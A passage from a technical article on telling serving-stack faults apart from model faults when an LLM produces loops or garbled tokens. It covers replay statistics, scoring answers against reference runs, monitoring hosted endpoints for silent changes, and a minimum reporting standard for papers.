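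The investigator should count breakdowns on each host and ignore changes in wording, which rounding alone can cause. The comparison is valid only if both hosts run unaltered weights. If the saved history already contains garbled text, the investigator should also replay the conversation from the last clean turn, because a healthy model may continue garbled text in its input.

Small differences between hosts can be due to chance. Suppose the original endpoint fails in 5 of 300 replays and the reference run fails in none. If both had the same failure rate, all five failures would fall on the original endpoint about 3% of the time. If the original endpoint had 12 failures and the reference run still had none, the chance would be about 1 in 4,600.

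### How many clean replays are enough

A few successful replays exclude very little. If a fault occurs in a share u of requests, the chance of N clean replays in a row is (1 − u)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. For replays it gives these limits:

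| Clean replays | Excludes rates above (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a fault at 3 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |

An investigator needs about 10,000 replays without a failure to rule out a fault as rare as those in Z.ai's stress test. For an agent's prompt of 100,000 tokens, that is a billion input tokens, which cost $3,000 at $3 per million before any caching discount.

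The bound also holds only if the check detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. A script that searches only for loops will miss a stray Thai word. If the check detects half of all failures, 300 clean replays exclude only failure rates above 2%.

The replays must also be independent and resemble the original conditions. With sticky routing, 10,000 replays in one session may all reach the same server. If they do, and one server in ten is faulty, the investigator has a 90% chance of testing only a healthy server.

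### Vary the conditions

If the replays stay clean, the fault may need conditions that the test lacked. The investigator should start from the conditions recorded at the time of the failure and change one at a time:

| Condition | Kind of fault it can reveal | Earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load | Timing errors in the cache | GLM-5 |
| Batch size | Compiled code that fails at some sizes | Claude's approximate top-k |
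| Hardware | Kernels that fail on some chips | ChatGPT in February 2024 |
| Context length | Wrong routing, or a cache that is too small | GLM-5.3 at Cloudflare |
| Idle time between turns | Errors in clearing or reloading history | Claude Code |

A failure rate that rises with load is strong evidence of a serving fault, unless the service switches to a different model when it is busy. A failure rate that rises with context length is ambiguous, because models also make more mistakes on long inputs. To tell the two causes apart, the investigator has to do the reference run at the same context lengths.

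Testing every combination isn't practical. Four levels of load, four batch sizes, three types of chip and four context lengths make 192 combinations. Replaying each one 300 times would take 57,600 replays and still miss most faults that occur in under 1% of a combination's replays. Diagnostic tools can also change the result, as they did with Claude's approximate top-k bug, so some runs should use the ordinary production build.

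### Score the bad answer itself

Scoring doesn't require reproducing the failure. The investigator joins the original prompt and the bad answer into one input and feeds it to a reference run. The model computes the probability of every token in the answer, given all the tokens before it, in a single pass without generating new text. According to *DiFR*, this is often three to five times as fast per token as generating text, because the engine can process all the positions in parallel.

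The investigator then applies the original temperature, top-p and top-k to the reference probabilities and checks whether the sampler could have chosen each token. Under top-p, a token is permitted only if the total probability of all the likelier tokens is below p. Here is an invented answer that turns into a loop, sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95:

| Position | Token in the answer | Its probability in the reference run | Total probability of likelier tokens | Permitted? |
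| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Save | 41% | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | the | 62% | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | file | 35% | 38% | Yes |
| 4 | and | 22% | 55% | Yes |
| 5 | restart | 48% | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | the | 71% | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 城 (Chinese for "city") | 0.00002% | 99.99% | No |
| 8 | 城 | 3% | 90% | Yes |
| 9 | 城 | 38% | 41% | Yes |
| 10 | 城 | 80% | 0 | Yes |
| 11 | 城 | 97% | 0 | Yes |

The token at position 7 is far outside the permitted set. A correct sampler working from correct logits could not have chosen it, so something in the serving stack went wrong at that step or shortly before it.

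This conclusion depends on the top-p setting. Without a cut-off, the sampler could draw from the least likely 0.01% of the distribution. If that tail held 0.01% of the probability at every step, a healthy 2,000-token answer would have an 18% chance of containing such a token. Penalties and enforced formats also change which tokens are permitted, so the investigator has to apply them to the reference run too. *API-TAIL* reports that hosts don't always disclose them.

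One token just outside the limit is weak evidence of a bug. *DiFR* tested correct installations of three models on different chips and software, and between 0.01% and 0.24% of their tokens fell outside the reference run's permitted set. At the higher rate, a 500-token answer would contain about one such token. Rounding can move a token across the limit if the probabilities of the likelier tokens add up to 94.9% in one run and 95.1% in the other, but it can't explain the token at position 7.

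The pattern of abnormal tokens can also narrow down the fault. A single impossible token in otherwise normal text suggests the sampler, while a long series of them suggests wrong logits or a damaged cache.

A clean score doesn't exclude every serving fault. If a sampler loses the word "cup" and writes "pot" instead, "pot" may still be well within the permitted set. Finding this fault requires pooling many answers and checking the positions where the reference run gives one token a probability of at least 99.9%. In 20,000 such positions, a healthy sampler should pick a different token about 20 times at most, so 100 times would be suspicious. Scoring also can't detect a harness fault like Claude Code's, because the answers fit the input the model received.

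### Find the first abnormal token

In the example's reference run, the probability of the Chinese word keeps rising after position 7. By position 11 it reaches 97%, which exceeds the top-p limit, so the word is the only token left and even a perfect sampler must continue the loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calls such a position locked. Without a cut-off, a loop whose next copy always has a 97% chance would survive 100 more copies only 4.8% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). With a top-p of 0.95, the same loop would certainly continue.

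In tests of eleven models on repeated sentences, it took between 5 and 71 repetitions for every token of the sentence to reach a probability of at least 90% in half of the cases. Pipis and colleagues found that their small experimental model became more likely to continue a loop the longer the loop lasted, even when only one in a thousand of its training examples was a loop.

The average token probability over the whole answer is misleading. If the loop runs for 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them have a very high probability, so the broken answer looks more predictable than ordinary prose. The investigator should look for the earliest token that the sampler could not have chosen and examine the text just before it.

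A further experiment can separate what triggered the loop from what sustained it. The investigator cuts the answer just before the first abnormal token and has the reference run continue it 300 times, then repeats the test with that token included. If loops occur only with the token included, the serving fault started the loop and the model's own tendency to repeat sustained it. If loops are just as common without the token, the model was already likely to loop before that point. When every token is permitted, including those at the start of the loop, the most likely cause is the weights and the sampling settings.

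### Replaying the random draws

*DiFR* develops scoring into a stricter test by reproducing the random part of sampling. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest result. The noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the whole random sequence, so a reference run with the same seed should choose nearly the same tokens. In all but one of the correct installations that *DiFR* tested, at least 97% of the tokens matched exactly. The score for each token is

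d = (ℓ_r + T·g_r) − (ℓ_h + T·g_h)

where ℓ is a logit, g the noise, T the temperature, r the token that the reference run chooses, and h the one that the host returned. If the two tokens are the same, d is zero. If rounding has swapped two nearly tied tokens, d is small, and if the host returned a token that should have lost clearly, d is large.

The table shows how well the average score separated faulty from correct installations of Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models to check. It gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a faulty sample scores higher than a correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

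| Simulated fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

*DiFR* also simulated a sampler bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random in 1% of draws. On Qwen3-30B, the average score failed to detect the bug because small harmless differences hid a few large ones. Counting only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. But a much rarer fault, such as one that hits 4 requests in 10,000, would be absent from most 10,000-token samples.

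Few hosts let customers control the seed in a way that a reference run can copy, but at temperature 0 there is no sampling noise to match, so anyone with the weights can run the check. *DiFR* did this with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. Groq came close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's score was consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference, so a high score is a reason to investigate further but doesn't identify the cause.

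### Watching a service for changes

Other methods look for changes over time, and some work without access to the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token. These fluctuate even on a stable service, so the test compares averages before and after each point in time. It found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

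*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that hide log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely, so at temperature 0 the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public notice that the host Together had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

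*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to obscure factual questions, including its consistent wrong answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another, with no false alarms in 16 controls. The test is meant to tolerate differences in how hosts run a model, so it would probably miss most serving bugs, but it is useful for ruling out that the host is running the wrong model.

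| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DiFR* | Weights, and either the seed or temperature 0 | AUC of 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens | One pass per answer |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities | AUC of 0.915 for small changes to the weights | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | Visible first token | AUC of 0.90 for small changes to the weights | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
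| *API-TAIL* | Weights and 200 answers | Detects some hosts that replace 10% of answers | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Fang and colleagues | Earlier answers from a trusted source | 155 of 155 substitutions | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Kimi | The published tests | Compares scores with Moonshot's own service | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs |

The detection rates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, and they can also depend on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that about 72 queries were enough to detect a 4-bit copy using a prompt with many plausible answers, but that a prompt with few did not reveal it. *API-TAIL* never detected one older Qwen model when that model supplied 10% of the answers under ordinary user settings.

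Monitoring works best for a lasting change that affects every request. An hourly check makes 8,760 requests a year, so a fault that affects 4 in 10,000 requests would show up in only three or four of them, and the averages would hide those. A one-letter prompt also can't trigger a fault that needs a long conversation. Log probabilities describe the model's output before the sampler acts on it, so tracking them would miss a sampler that drops good tokens. A sudden change on the day complaints begin is still valuable evidence, but neither monitoring method can distinguish a serving fault from a new version of the model.

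### What users, researchers and providers can establish

A user can save the request, check the harness, repeat the input at different times and compare hosts. These checks may show that a failure is intermittent or specific to one host. But the user usually can't choose the server, batch size or chip, so they can't rule out a rare fault.

An outside researcher who has the weights can score the output and may be able to show that a particular token was impossible under the stated settings, even if the host never repeats the mistake. The researcher still can't tell which kernel or machine was responsible, and depends on the host for an accurate list of settings.

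When the weights are closed and the provider hides the probabilities, outsiders can't score an answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that statistical tests can then only compare a service with its own past answers. To detect a change, someone must have collected answers before the trouble began. The test with tied tokens may also fail if the provider hides the model's reasoning, as happened on two endpoints, because the first token isn't visible. Researchers can sometimes compare two platforms that sell the same closed model. For example, Claude's routing bug was far rarer on Amazon Bedrock than on Anthropic's own service. A difference between platforms suggests a serving fault, but agreement is only weak evidence against one, since both may use the same code.

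The provider has the weights, the logs and the hardware, so it can carry out every step. It can score a random sample of its traffic without anyone reading the conversations. If production and the reference run use the same hardware and batch-invariant kernels, the tokens should match exactly, and any difference is worth investigating. Speculative decoding makes the comparison harder, and *DiFR* proposes but does not test a way to handle it.

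Cryptographic proofs could eventually let outsiders check a closed model without seeing its weights. An existing system needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days for 2,000 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof anyone could check on an ordinary processor. The provider would commit in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then prove that nearly all of the computation followed them. Such a proof would expose many kernel and sampler faults, but a small number of violations would still pass, as would a wrong setting the provider had committed to.

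### A minimum standard for papers

A paper that attributes a behavioural breakdown to a model should meet at least these conditions:

1. **Set-up.** State the model version, host, harness, dates and all sampling settings, and say which settings the host does not disclose.
2. **Evidence.** Publish the exact input and the complete output of each breakdown it presents, with token numbers where they are available. If privacy prevents this, publish a case without private data that shows the same failure.
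3. **Counts.** Report how many runs the researchers made, how many failed and how they recognised a failure. For clean control runs, give the 95% upper bound.
4. **A second serving stack.** Repeat the experiment on another engine or host. For an open model, include a reference run and the score of the first abnormal token.
5. **Closed models.** Repeat the test on several days and on a second platform if one exists. Send the request numbers to the provider and report its answer, or that it gave none.
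6. **The claim.** Attribute the breakdown to the model only if it persists in a reference run with the correct input. If the researchers could test only one hosted service, the paper should attribute the breakdown to that service on those dates and leave the cause open.
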